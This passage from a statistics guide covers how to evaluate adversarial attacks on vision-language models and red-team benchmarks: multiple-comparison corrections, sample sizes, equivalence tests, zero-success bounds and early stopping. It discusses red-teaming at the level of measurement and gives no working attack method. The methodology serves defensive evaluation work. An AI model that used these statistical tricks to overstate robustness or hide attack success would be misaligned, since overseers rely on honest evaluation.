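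This works only if the evaluator uses the second set once. If they dislike the result, pick another version using the first set and test again, they have made a second comparison. All questions about an image also have to go into the same set. Otherwise, a version may be chosen partly because it suits images that appear again in the test.

Some attacks search for the best pixel pattern for each image separately. This search is part of the attack, because an attacker would repeat it for every new image, so held-out images cannot separate the two. The evaluator should run the whole search on the held-out images and count a success only if the final pattern also works in a fresh run of the model. Otherwise, a lucky answer during the search could count as a success.

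## Many comparisons: the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of even one false positive, which suits an evaluator who will defend every significant result. Someone who screens 40 attacks to decide which ones to study further needs less protection. If 20 attacks are significant and one is a false positive, they waste some follow-up work, but the list is still useful.

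Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed an error rate for this situation. Suppose a family of comparisons gives *R* significant results, of which *V* are false positives. The false discovery rate is the average of *V*/*R* over many repetitions of the evaluation, with *V*/*R* counted as zero when nothing is significant.

The false discovery rate can be much lower than the familywise error rate. Suppose that 20 of the 40 attacks are useless and the other 20 are so strong that they always pass. If the tests are independent and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is run at the 5% level, false positives make up 2.5% of the passing attacks on average, but the chance of at least one false positive is 41%. Holm keeps that chance at or below 5%.

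If none of the attacks works, every significant result is false, so the false share is 1 whenever any result is significant. The false discovery rate then equals the familywise error rate, as Benjamini and Hochberg point out. An evaluator who tests 40 useless attacks gets the same 5% limit on the chance of any false positive as with Bonferroni. The procedure is more lenient about that chance only when some attacks work.

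### The procedure

1. Sort the *M* p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with α/*M*, the second with 2α/*M*, the third with 3α/*M*, and so on.
3. Find the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold.
4. Call that result and all those with smaller p-values significant.

For the ten p-values from the previous section, with α = 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Adjusted p-value | Significant under |
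|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.001 | all three |
| 2 | 0.0012 | 0.010 | 0.006 | all three |
| 3 | 0.0047 | 0.015 | 0.016 | all three |
| 4 | 0.0070 | 0.020 | 0.018 | Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.028 | Benjamini–Hochberg only |
| 6 | 0.021 | 0.030 | 0.035 | Benjamini–Hochberg only |
| 7 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.046 | Benjamini–Hochberg only |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.040 | 0.11 | none |
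| 9 | 0.31 | 0.045 | 0.34 | none |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.050 | 0.74 | none |

The procedure keeps seven results, compared with three for Bonferroni and four for Holm. Its thresholds come from an estimate of the share of false positives among the results it keeps. If none of the ten attacks had an effect, 10 × 0.035 = 0.35 p-values would fall at or below 0.035 on average. Seven did, so the estimated share is at most 0.35/7, or 5%.

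To get the adjusted p-values, the evaluator multiplies each p-value by *M* and divides by its rank. If a p-value's adjusted value is higher than that of a larger p-value, the lower adjusted value replaces it.

Holm's procedure stops at the first p-value that misses its threshold, but Benjamini–Hochberg continues to the larger ones. In a family of two tests with p-values of 0.03 and 0.04, Holm finds neither result significant. Benjamini–Hochberg finds both significant, because 0.04 is below its threshold of 0.05 and every smaller p-value then counts as significant too. At the same level, it always finds at least as many significant results as Holm.

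### Why it works for independent comparisons

Each useless attack adds 1/*R* to the false share if it is significant and nothing otherwise. The false discovery rate is the sum of the useless attacks' average contributions, so we only need to work out one.

Let *R*′ be the number of significant results the procedure gives when one useless attack's p-value is replaced with zero. If the attack was already significant, the replacement doesn't change this number, so *R*′ equals *R*. The attack is therefore significant exactly when its real p-value is at or below α*R*′/*M*.

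*R*′ depends only on the other p-values. If the comparisons are independent, the useless attack's p-value is at or below α*R*′/*M* with a probability of at most α*R*′/*M*. In that case it contributes 1/*R*′, so its average contribution is at most

(α*R*′/*M*) × (1/*R*′) = α/*M*

If *M*₀ of the *M* attacks are useless, the false discovery rate is at most α*M*₀/*M*, which is never more than α. This bound holds however strong the real effects are.

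### Attacks that share a clean run

Comparisons in an attack evaluation are rarely independent. If the model happens to make six fewer errors than usual on the 200 clean images, every attack compared with that run looks 3 percentage points more effective. Different models also tend to fail on the same images. Kotawala notes that strong language models solve overlapping sets of questions, and suggests adapting sample-size formulas for comparisons that share models.

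The proof assumes that the other p-values give no information about the useless attack's own p-value, and this assumption can fail. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, proved that the procedure still works under a form of positive dependence. Their condition applies to every event that remains true when p-values rise, such as "all the other p-values are above 0.05". For every useless attack, the probability of such an event must never fall as the attack's own p-value rises. Roughly, a high p-value for a useless attack must not make low p-values elsewhere more likely.

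Benjamini and Yekutieli list comparisons of many treatments with a single control among the cases where the procedure still controls the false discovery rate, and attacks compared with the same clean run fit this description. For one-sided tests with approximately normal statistics, it is enough that each ineffective attack's statistic has no negative correlation with any other. Comparisons between models can violate this condition. If we test whether model A is more vulnerable than B and whether B is more vulnerable than C, a chance overestimate of B's vulnerability lowers the first statistic and raises the second.

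Two-sided tests can violate the condition even when all the correlations are positive. Suppose a useless attack and an effective one share a clean run, their *z* statistics have a correlation of 0.5, and the effective attack's *z* averages 3. If the useless attack's *z* is 0, its p-value is 1, and the effective attack has an 89% chance of being significant at the 5% level. If the useless attack's *z* is 3 or −3, its p-value is 0.003. The effective attack's average *z* then moves up to 4.5 or down to 1.5, and its overall chance of being significant falls to 65%. A higher p-value for the useless attack can therefore make a low p-value for the effective attack more likely, which violates the condition.

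### How much dependence matters

Statisticians long believed that the procedure controlled the false discovery rate for two-sided normal tests anyway, because simulations supported this. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) disproved it with a proof that the AI model GPT-5.6 Pro found. In the counterexample, 96% of the tests have no real effect and one shared source of noise influences them all. When the procedure is set to keep the false discovery rate at or below 1%, the actual rate exceeds 1.04% with enough tests.

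The counterexample is relevant to attacks compared with a shared clean run, though it may look artificial because the noise pushes the statistics with no real effect one way and the others the opposite way. Two-sided p-values ignore signs, so reversing the sign of every statistic with no real effect leaves the p-values unchanged and makes all the correlations positive, as they usually are with a shared clean run. Similarly, a clean run that happened to have many errors would make useless attacks appear to improve accuracy and hide part of the damage from effective ones.

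The excess in Dobriban's example is small, however. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, calculated that the rate is about 1.02% with 20,000 tests and approaches 1.16% as the number of tests grows. At very strict levels, the true rate can be many times the stated one, as Lei (2026) showed in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*. *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (2026) proves that, for normally distributed test statistics, the true rate at stated level α has an upper bound of order α log(1/α), so a low enough stated level will always bring the true rate down to the desired one.

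Sun also explains why the average usually stays close to its target. When shared noise gives comparisons with no real effect too many small p-values, the number of significant results rises, and so does the threshold. The excess of false positives is proportionally smaller at a higher threshold, which partly offsets the error.

The false share in a single evaluation is much less stable. Sun simulated 10,000 tests, 90% of which had no real effect, at a level of 10%, so the expected false share was 9%. With independent tests, the share typically differed from this by about 1 percentage point. With correlations of about 0.1, the average hardly changed, but the share typically differed from it by about 5 points. Attacks that share a clean run often have correlations nearer 0.5, so their false positives will tend to occur together. Using a fresh clean run for each attack would remove the dependence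 caused by random variation between runs, but not the dependence caused by using the same images.

### The Benjamini–Yekutieli version

Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a version that works under any dependence. The evaluator divides α by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*M* and then runs the same procedure.

The sum comes from the worst case. Suppose the range of p-values from 0 to α is split into *M* bands of width α/*M*. A useless attack has a p-value in the *k*th band with a probability of about α/*M*, and is then significant only if at least *k* results are. It therefore adds at most 1/*k* to the share of significant results that are false. Adding up the bands gives an average contribution of at most (α/*M*) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*M*) for each useless attack. Dividing α by the sum in parentheses cancels that factor.

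For ten comparisons, the sum is 2.93, so α falls from 0.05 to 0.0171. The first four thresholds are 0.0017, 0.0034, 0.0051 and 0.0068. Three of the ten results remain significant, because the fourth p-value, 0.0070, is slightly above its threshold and the later ones exceed theirs by more.

That is one fewer than Holm, which also works under any dependence and gives a stronger guarantee. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure is more useful in larger families with many real effects. With 40 comparisons, its thresholds are more lenient than Holm's from the fifth rank to the thirty-sixth. In a family of ten, an evaluator worried about dependence should usually choose Holm.

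### Easy successes help doubtful results

The p-value of 0.032 in the list of ten passes only because six others are smaller. In a family of 0.032, 0.31 and 0.74, its threshold would be 0.0167 and its adjusted p-value 0.096, so none of the three would be significant.

An evaluator could exploit this by adding easy tests to the family. Adding three attacks that are certain to work, such as pixel attacks with an enormous budget, would move the p-value of 0.032 to rank four of six, where the threshold is 0.033. The doubtful attack would then count as significant, although the evidence for it had not changed. With enough easy successes, the threshold for the next result approaches the uncorrected 5%. Adding several near-identical versions of one successful attack has the same effect.

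This trick does not work with Holm's procedure. It first rejects the null hypotheses for the three certain successes, then compares 0.032 with 0.05/3, the same threshold it would use if they had never been in the family.

The leniency can reasonably be defended when the attacks are similar. If most attacks of a certain type work, another attack of that type is more likely to work too, so it makes sense to ask for less evidence. This reasoning does not apply to an attack that the evaluator included only because it was sure to succeed, so such attacks should stay out of the family. The evaluator also has to fix the list of attacks before seeing the results.

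### The guarantee covers the whole list

A false discovery rate of 5% describes the significant results as a group, not the chance that each one is false. Results near the threshold are more doubtful than those with the smallest p-values. In the list of ten, the estimate behind the thresholds allows for 0.1 false positives among the four p-values below 0.01, or 2.5%, and 0.25 among the three between 0.01 and 0.035, or about 8%.

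The guarantee also doesn't carry over to a subset of results picked out later. Suppose an evaluator tests eight attacks on five models. Four models are so vulnerable that all 32 of their comparisons are certain to be significant, and the fifth model resists every attack. With 32 results already significant, the threshold for the next one is 33 × 0.05/40 = 0.041. If the tests are independent, there is a 29% chance that at least one attack on the fifth model is wrongly declared to have an effect.

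The false discovery rate across the whole table is only 1%, which is within the procedure's limit. But any significant result for the fifth model is a false positive. If readers will want a verdict on each model, the evaluator should run the procedure separately for each one. The chance of wrongly calling the fifth model vulnerable would then be at most 5%.

### A test with planted effects

In real evaluations, nobody knows which significant results are false. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, got around this with synthetic data. They were studying whether language models treat people with a particular combination of identities differently from what each identity alone would predict. They built datasets from real model answers, removed all such interactions, and then added interactions of known size to a few of the 738 subgroups.

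One of the methods they tested runs a separate regression for each question or personality scale. They combined it with different corrections:

| Where they planted the effects | Bonferroni: effects found | Bonferroni: correct flags | Benjamini–Hochberg: effects found | Benjamini–Hochberg: correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In subgroups flagged in real answers | 77.6% | 93% | 89.3% | 64% |
| In a single question | 99.2% | 15% | 99.7% | 5% |
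| In answers rounded to a questionnaire scale | 85.9% | 20% | 95.6% | 7% |

Holm gave almost the same results as Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg found more of the planted effects each time, but a much larger share of its flags were false. In the first row, it found another 12% of the effects, while the share of false flags rose from 7% to 36%.

A false share of 36% is far above 5%, but only partly because of the correction. The regressions' standard errors were often too small, which made the p-values too small before any correction. When the data contained no planted effects, Bonferroni flagged something in 36% of the datasets behind the first row and Benjamini–Hochberg in 38%, when both figures should have been at most 5%. With standard errors that allow for unequal noise, 98% of Bonferroni's flags in the first row were correct. Rahul and colleagues did not try Benjamini–Hochberg with those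 standard errors.

The table counts subgroups, although the method tests each subgroup on every question or scale, and this probably contributed as well. A real effect can show up on several scales and still count as one correct subgroup, while false positives scattered over different subgroups each count separately. Even with valid p-values, if 5% of the significant results were false, the share of false subgroups could be larger. The same would happen to an evaluator who tests each attack on 20 kinds of question and then reports how many attacks worked on at least one.

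The study is therefore weak evidence about how Benjamini–Hochberg performs with sound p-values, but good evidence that a lenient correction lets unsound ones produce more false positives. In attack evaluations, p-values can be too small because the test treated questions about the same image as independent or because the scorer made more mistakes on attacked answers. The evaluator should fix such problems before choosing a correction.

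### Altering a few p-values

Chen, Szechtman and Seri (2025), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, studied someone who deliberately tampers with the list. Their adversary sees all the p-values, knows which tests have no real effect, and lowers a few of those tests' p-values just enough for them to pass. In their simulations, 900 of 1,000 tests had no real effect and the level was 10%, so the normal false discovery rate was 9%. The rate after tampering depended on how far the other 100 tests' *z* statistics were from zero on average:

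| P-values altered | Average *z* of 0 | Average *z* of 1 | Average *z* of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 75% | 14% |
| 10 | 99% | 84% | 36% |
| 100 | 99% | 91% | 72% |

When the effects are weak, the procedure usually finds nothing else, so a single altered p-value becomes the only result on the list and the false share is 100%. Strong effects already produce a long list, so one false entry barely changes that share.

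A p-value that someone has pushed close to zero would pass Bonferroni too, so the 99% figure is not specific to Benjamini–Hochberg. The procedure does have a weakness that Bonferroni lacks, which is that altering one p-value raises the threshold for the others. At an average *z* of 2, altering one p-value added an average of 1.9 significant results, including the altered one.

Chen, Szechtman and Seri also tried this on real credit card data, using a detector that gives each transaction a p-value. They tested 1,000 transactions, 100 of them fraudulent. Altering one p-value raised the average false share from 9% to 10%, and altering 20 raised it to 31%.

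A mislabelled file or a scoring bug can produce a tiny p-value for a useless attack, which then makes it easier for other doubtful results to pass. Checking the raw answers behind the smallest p-values before running the procedure can catch these errors.

### Screening and headline claims

The choice of correction sometimes makes no difference. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (Choi, 2026) studied why people disagree about whether one sentence follows from another. Replacing Holm with Benjamini–Hochberg changed none of the conclusions, either for the 11 main comparisons or for all 79 planned ones. In Kotawala's 40 comparisons between language models, every significant difference above 5 points remained significant after Benjamini–Hochberg. The choice matters when many p-values lie between about 0.001 and 0.05, as they do in the list of ten.

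Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the better choice for exploratory screening, because a false alarm leads only to a follow-up test, while a missed attack may never be tested again. The procedure can also detect an effect from fewer discordant pairs. Ten discordant pairs in one direction are too few to pass Bonferroni in a family of 40, but they are enough for Benjamini–Hochberg if at least one other p-value is at least as small. Evaluators who can run many follow-up tests can set the level at 10% or 20%, provided they choose it in advance.

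Holm's method is safer for a headline claim about a particular attack or model, because controlling the false discovery rate gives no guarantee about any single result. The same applies to a vendor deciding whether to withdraw a product because of one reported vulnerability.

Some statisticians would object that this is too strict. Benjamini and Hochberg introduced their method partly because they saw faults in the familywise approach, and that approach's loss of power is serious in security work. Their case is strongest when the main claim is about the attacks as a group. "Seven of the ten attacks raised the error rate" is still a fair summary if one of the seven is a false positive, and Holm's count of four would probably understate the danger.

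An evaluator who can get more images can use both procedures. They can screen all ten attacks with Benjamini–Hochberg, rerun the seven that pass on fresh images, and apply Holm to the new p-values. The smallest new p-value would have to be at or below 0.05/7, or 0.0071, instead of 0.005. Luck in the screening would not inflate the effects estimated from the fresh images.

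## How many images are needed, and what a non-significant result means

If an evaluator reruns promising attacks on too few fresh images, the test will probably miss a real effect, and readers may take the non-significant result as evidence that the model is safe.

### Connor's formula

The number of images depends on the significance level, the desired power, the net change δ that the evaluator wants to detect, and the flip rate *f*. R. J. Connor published a formula for paired yes-or-no data in 1987, and SAS's *The POWER Procedure*, a software manual, writes it out. For a two-sided test, it is approximately

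*N* = (*z*₁√*f* + *z*₂√(*f* − δ²))²/δ²

- *z*₁ is the number of standard errors from zero that a result must reach to be significant, which is 1.96 at the 5% level.
- *z*₂ sets the power and is 0.84 for 80%, because a normally distributed estimate has an 80% chance of landing above a point 0.84 standard errors below its average.
- √*f* is the standard deviation of one pair's score (+1 for *b*, −1 for *c*, 0 otherwise) if the attack has no net effect.
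- √(*f* − δ²) is the same standard deviation if the net change really is δ.

With *N* images, an observed net change is significant if it exceeds *z*₁√(*f*/*N*). For 80% power, the true net change δ must be *z*₂√((*f* − δ²)/*N*) above that threshold. Setting δ equal to the sum of these two terms and solving for *N* gives the formula.

In the invented evaluation, δ is 0.08 and *f* is 0.16, so

*N* = (1.96 × 0.400 + 0.84 × 0.392)²/0.0064 ≈ 194 images

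A Bonferroni correction for ten comparisons raises *z*₁ to 2.81 and the number of pairs needed to 330. The usual formula for an unpaired test gives 295 images per condition. If the two sets are separate, that means 590 runs, compared with 388 for 194 pairs. If several questions share an image, the evaluator also has to multiply the number of pairs by the design effect. A design effect of 2.2 would increase 194 pairs to 427.

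These figures are approximate. According to SAS, Connor's formula tends to overestimate the number of pairs slightly, while Miettinen's is usually a little more accurate but can underestimate it. Miettinen's formula gives 185 here. Both formulas assume the chi-squared version of McNemar's test. The exact version would have only about 76% power with 194 images, and would need roughly 20 more to reach 80%.

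The number of images needed depends most on the net change in accuracy. At a flip rate of 16%, detecting a 4-point change takes 783 images, about four times as many as an 8-point change. If the weaker attack also flips half as many answers, 391 images are enough. Strong attacks can be detected with far fewer. In the surgical video study, on-screen text lowered one model's accuracy by 41 points, and detecting a change that large takes about 19 pairs if 45% of the outcomes flip.

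### Estimating the flip rate

Two attacks with the same net change can need very different numbers of images. For a net change of 8 points at the 5% level and 80% power:

| Flip rate | Share of flips in the attacker's favour | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 100% | 96 |
| 12% | 83% | 145 |
| 16% | 75% | 194 |
| 28% | 64% | 342 |
| 40% | 60% | 489 |

The number of images needed grows almost in proportion to the flip rate, because flips that cancel out add noise to the net change without adding to its size. The two extreme tables in the first section have flip rates of 8% and 28%, but they share the same clean rate and the same attacked rate. An evaluator who plans from the clean and attacked rates alone could therefore misjudge the number of images by a factor of more than three.

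Stata's *power pairedproportions* command for planning McNemar's test accepts either the expected shares of pairs in *b* and *c* or the two overall rates and the correlation between the runs. The second form is convenient when an earlier paper reports a correlation for a similar model and attack.

Otherwise, the evaluator can run a small pilot. If 8 of 50 pilot images flip, the estimated flip rate is 16%, but the 95% interval runs from about 8% to 29%. The required number of images could then range from about 100 to 350, so planning for a rate above the estimate is prudent.

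The pilot should supply only the flip rate. The net change in the formula should be the smallest change that would matter in practice, such as the rise in errors that would stop a company from releasing the model. A pilot of 50 images estimates the net change very imprecisely, and a pilot that overstates it by chance leads to a main study that is too small.

The pilot can also be the first part of the main study. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, describes using interim data from such an internal pilot to reassess the sample size. For McNemar's test, the evaluator can do this safely by looking only at the total *b* + *c*, not at *b* and *c* separately.

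### A shortcut that gives half the number

Many people who plan a paired comparison have only a sample-size calculator for unpaired rates. Kotawala shows that multiplying its answer by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the runs, can give about half the correct number.

The shortcut uses the formula (*z*₁ + *z*₂)²/*h*², where Cohen's *h* measures the distance between two rates. This formula includes the random variation of only one rate, but both rates vary, so it needs an extra factor of 2 before the adjustment for pairing. In Kotawala's example, the accuracies are 65% and 60% and the correlation is 0.3. The formula gives 736, and multiplying by 0.7 to adjust for pairing gives 515 questions instead of the correct 1,028.

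For the invented evaluation, the shortcut would give about 93 images instead of 194, which would reduce the power from 80% to about 49%. Calculators follow different conventions, so it helps to test one with accuracies of 65% and 60% before relying on it. A calculator that returns 1,471 has included both sources of variation, and one that returns 736 has not.

### Leaderboard gaps

Kotawala also checked whether public benchmarks have enough questions for the gaps they display. The 40 comparisons were between five small language models on four benchmarks. For each, Kotawala calculated how many questions it would take to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. In 11 of the 40, the benchmark had too few:

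| Observed gap | Comparisons | Too few questions | Too few after Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 points | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 to 5 points | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Over 5 points | 23 | 0 | 1 |

Correcting for 40 comparisons multiplies the required number by 2.11, which raises the count from 11 to 14. In the invented evaluation, it would raise the number of images needed from 194 to 411.

Kotawala checked the formula on real data by drawing 1,000 samples of the recommended size from each of three of the comparisons. McNemar's test detected the gap in 80% to 83% of these samples, but in only 69% to 72% when the samples had 20% fewer questions.

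The count of 11 is based on the observed gaps instead of gaps chosen in advance, so, as Kotawala points out, the calculation adds no information beyond the p-value for a single comparison. A result exactly at the 5% threshold always appears to have about half the questions it needs. For example, the HellaSwag comparison with p = 0.049 used 10,042 questions and would need 20,255. The calculation is useful for designing the next benchmark, but an evaluator cannot use it to argue that a non-significant result was really significant, or the reverse.

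### Why a non-significant result is not evidence of robustness

A test with 80% power misses one real effect in five, and many evaluations have far less power. If an attack truly raises the error rate by 3 points and flips 16% of outcomes, the chi-squared version of McNemar's test would detect the rise only about 18% of the time with 200 images. To be significant, the observed rise would have to be at least about 5.5 points, nearly twice the true effect.

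Suppose the evaluator runs the attack from the invented evaluation on a second model, and the split is 14 to 8 instead of 24 to 8. The net change is 3 points and the p-value is 0.20. The data support the claim that the attack works on the first model, but they don't show that the second is robust or that the two models differ in robustness.

The standard error of the second model's net change is 2.3 points, so the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit is 3 + 1.645 × 2.3 = 6.8 points. An attack that raised the error rate by 6 points could therefore have produced this result. A significant result for one model and a non-significant one for the other do not establish that the models differ. Their net changes differ by 5 points, and if their results were independent, the standard error of that difference would be 3.6 points and the p-value 0.17. Because both models saw the same images, a better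 test subtracts one model's change score from the other's on each image and analyses those differences.

The upper confidence limit on the attack's effect is more informative than the phrase "not significant". Two tests could both give a p-value of 0.20, one with an upper limit of 6.8 points and the other with an upper limit of 0.4 points, but only the second gives good reason to think the attack does little harm.

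### Testing whether an effect is small enough

To support a claim that an attack has little effect, the evaluator can use an equivalence test. The null hypothesis is that the net change is at least as large as some margin, and rejecting it supports the claim. The evaluator has to choose the margin before seeing the results, because anyone who had already seen an upper limit of 6.8 points could set the margin at 7 and report success.

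The standard method uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. For the second model, the 90% interval runs from −0.8 to 6.8 points. With a margin of 5 points either way, 200 images were too few to show either a significant effect or equivalence.

Sheng and colleagues applied this rule to their simulated robot arm, with a margin of 5 points fixed in advance. They compared their trained recovery program with a simple script that moves the arm back to an earlier position. The script's success rate was 0.7 points higher, with a 90% interval from −2.6 to 4.0, which is within the margin. But a second calculation, which cancelled out drift between sessions, gave an interval that extended beyond the margin, so they reported "no difference detected" and did not claim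 equivalence. They also note that their margin is 37% of the 13.5-point gain they measured, so even an equivalent result could be consistent with a fairly large difference.

When the only concern is harm, the evaluator only needs to check whether the one-sided upper confidence limit on the harm is below a margin of, say, 5 points. If the attack has no net effect but 10% of outcomes flip, this takes about 248 images for 80% power. Ruling out changes of 5 points in both directions takes about 343. With a margin of 2 points, the one-sided test needs about 1,550, so demonstrating robustness often takes more images than demonstrating that an attack works.

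An attack whose changes cancel out can pass an equivalence test, so the evaluator should report the flip rate too.

### When no attacked image succeeds

Targeted attacks often produce no successes. If the true success rate is *p*, the probability of zero successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is approximately 3/*n*. Zero successes on 200 attacked images are therefore compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5%. If the target phrase never appears for clean images, the same limit applies to the net change.

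In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this rule to text benchmarks that try to provoke harmful answers. Zero harmful answers to 520 prompts give an upper limit of 0.57% on the true rate. If a model's true rate is 1%, an evaluator needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of seeing no harmful answers to at most 5%. If the true rate is 0.1%, the evaluator needs 2,995 prompts, and a test with only 520 would find no harmful answers 59% of the time.

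Setting an upper limit on one model's rate takes fewer prompts than comparing two models' rates. Kaur calculates that an unpaired one-sided test needs about 3,679 prompts per model to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power, over 12 times the 299 needed for the upper limit.

The attempts have to be independent. If 200 attempts come from five questions on each of 40 images, using *n* = 40 is safer and gives a limit of about 7.5% for the share of images on which at least one question succeeds. When an attacker adjusts each attempt after seeing the previous answer, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial.

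The limit also applies only to the attack that the evaluator ran, on images like those tested. Zero successes with one fixed pixel pattern provide no upper limit on the success rate of an attacker who has a larger pixel budget or who designs a new pattern to get around the model's defences.

A failed attack is better evidence of robustness if the same attack usually works on vulnerable models. Kaur recommends measuring this on a model known to be vulnerable, called a positive control. Suppose a skilled campaign succeeds against 90% of vulnerable models and 10% of sound ones. One failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is vulnerable by nine. Fixed prompts that succeed 0.1% of the time on a vulnerable model and 0.05% on a sound one would have to fail about 4,400 times in a row to give the same evidence. If an attack also fails on the positive control, its failure on the model of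 interest is no evidence of robustness.

### Trivial effects in large samples

In very large evaluations, the problem is that even tiny changes can be statistically significant. At a flip rate of 16%, the smallest significant net change is about 5.5 points with 200 images but 0.55 points with 20,000. Kübler and colleagues report that their tests can detect accuracy losses as small as 0.3 points. In Kotawala's analysis of a benchmark with 12,032 questions, a gap of 0.86 points between two models had a p-value of 0.007.

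Whether such an effect matters depends on how people use the model. A rise of half a percentage point is probably unimportant to someone choosing between two defences that each stop most attacks, but it means 5,000 extra errors in a million images. The p-value doesn't show whether an effect is large enough to matter, so the evaluator should compare the confidence interval with the smallest change that would.

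A result can be both significant and equivalent. Kübler and colleagues, for example, measured a 0.79-point accuracy loss after compression. Its 90% interval is about 0.5 to 1.1 points, which excludes zero, so the loss is real. The interval also lies within a 2-point equivalence margin, so anyone who had chosen that margin would consider the loss acceptable.

With many images, small scoring errors can also produce a significant result. With 20,000 images, a scorer whose false-positive rate is 1 percentage point higher on attacked answers would probably make a useless attack look effective.

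### Stopping early

Running a VLM on thousands of images costs money, so evaluators are tempted to check the p-value as results arrive and stop once it falls below 0.05. This gives a useless attack several chances to look effective. The p-value rises and falls as images accumulate, and the evaluator stops at a low point that further images might have reversed. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the resulting false-positive rates for equally spaced tests at the 5% level:

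| Number of tests | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

The figures are for normally distributed outcomes, but the paper notes that other outcomes behave similarly. An evaluator who tests after every 50 images, up to 200, has a false-positive rate of about 13%. Adding images because the first p-value was 0.08 also raises the false-positive rate, since the evaluator would have stopped if it had been 0.04.

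The problem is worse when several models are compared. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models and checked it 200 times as results came in. Standard methods at the 5% level produced at least one false conclusion about the ranking in 30% to 51% of the runs, depending on the method.

One remedy is a group sequential design, which fixes the number of checks in advance and uses a stricter significance threshold at each. With four equally spaced checks, a threshold of about 0.018 at each check keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. A Bonferroni correction would set the threshold at 0.0125, which is stricter than necessary because each check includes all the earlier data.

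Anytime-valid tests let the evaluator check the results after every image and stop at any time. Khosravi and Huo explain them with an imaginary gambler. In the version that Kotawala uses for paired data, the gambler bets only on discordant pairs. Suppose the gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that 75% of the flips favour the attacker. Each pair in *b* multiplies the gambler's capital by 1.5, and each pair in *c* multiplies it by 0.5. If the attack has no net effect, a discordant pair is equally likely to fall in *b* or *c*, so the capital stays at 1 on average. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 to 1/20, or 5%, however often the evaluator checks. The evaluator can therefore declare the attack effective as soon as the capital reaches 20.

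After 24 pairs in *b* and 8 in *c*, this gambler would have about 66 units. But nobody knows beforehand that 75% is a good guess, so Kotawala averages the capital of 98 gamblers whose guesses run from 1% to 99%, leaving out 50%. Their average is 12.6, below the required 20. The same data that give p = 0.0047 in a single planned test are therefore not yet significant under continuous checking. If the pattern continued, the average would reach 20 after about 225 images, with a split of 27 to 9.

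In Kotawala's simulations of two benchmark comparisons, the anytime-valid test needed on average 1.8 to 2.3 times as many questions as a fixed-size test planned for 80% power. It is therefore a poor choice when the evaluator can predict the effect fairly well and will run all the images anyway. It saves the most images when an attack turns out to be much stronger than expected. Testing can stop after eight discordant pairs in a row in the attacker's favour, which an attack that changes half the answers would produce in about 16 images.

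*Always Valid Inference* (2015) developed the same idea for companies that compare two versions of a website and watch the results continuously. Its p-values remain valid whenever the user stops. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends the approach to audits in which earlier results influence which cases the auditor tries next. An evaluator testing several attacks can apply a Bonferroni correction by raising the required capital, for example from 20 to 200 for ten attacks.

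Some evaluators care more about getting a precise estimate than about whether the result is significant. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends a Bayesian rule that ends the evaluation once the estimate is precise enough for its purpose. This rule is much less likely to favour a positive result than stopping at p < 0.05, because precision depends mainly on the number of discordant pairs and hardly at all on which kind of discordant pair is more common. It still requires the images to come in random order and the model to stay the same throughout. If all the easy images came first, an evaluation that stopped early would understate the damage from the attack, even if its interval were narrow.
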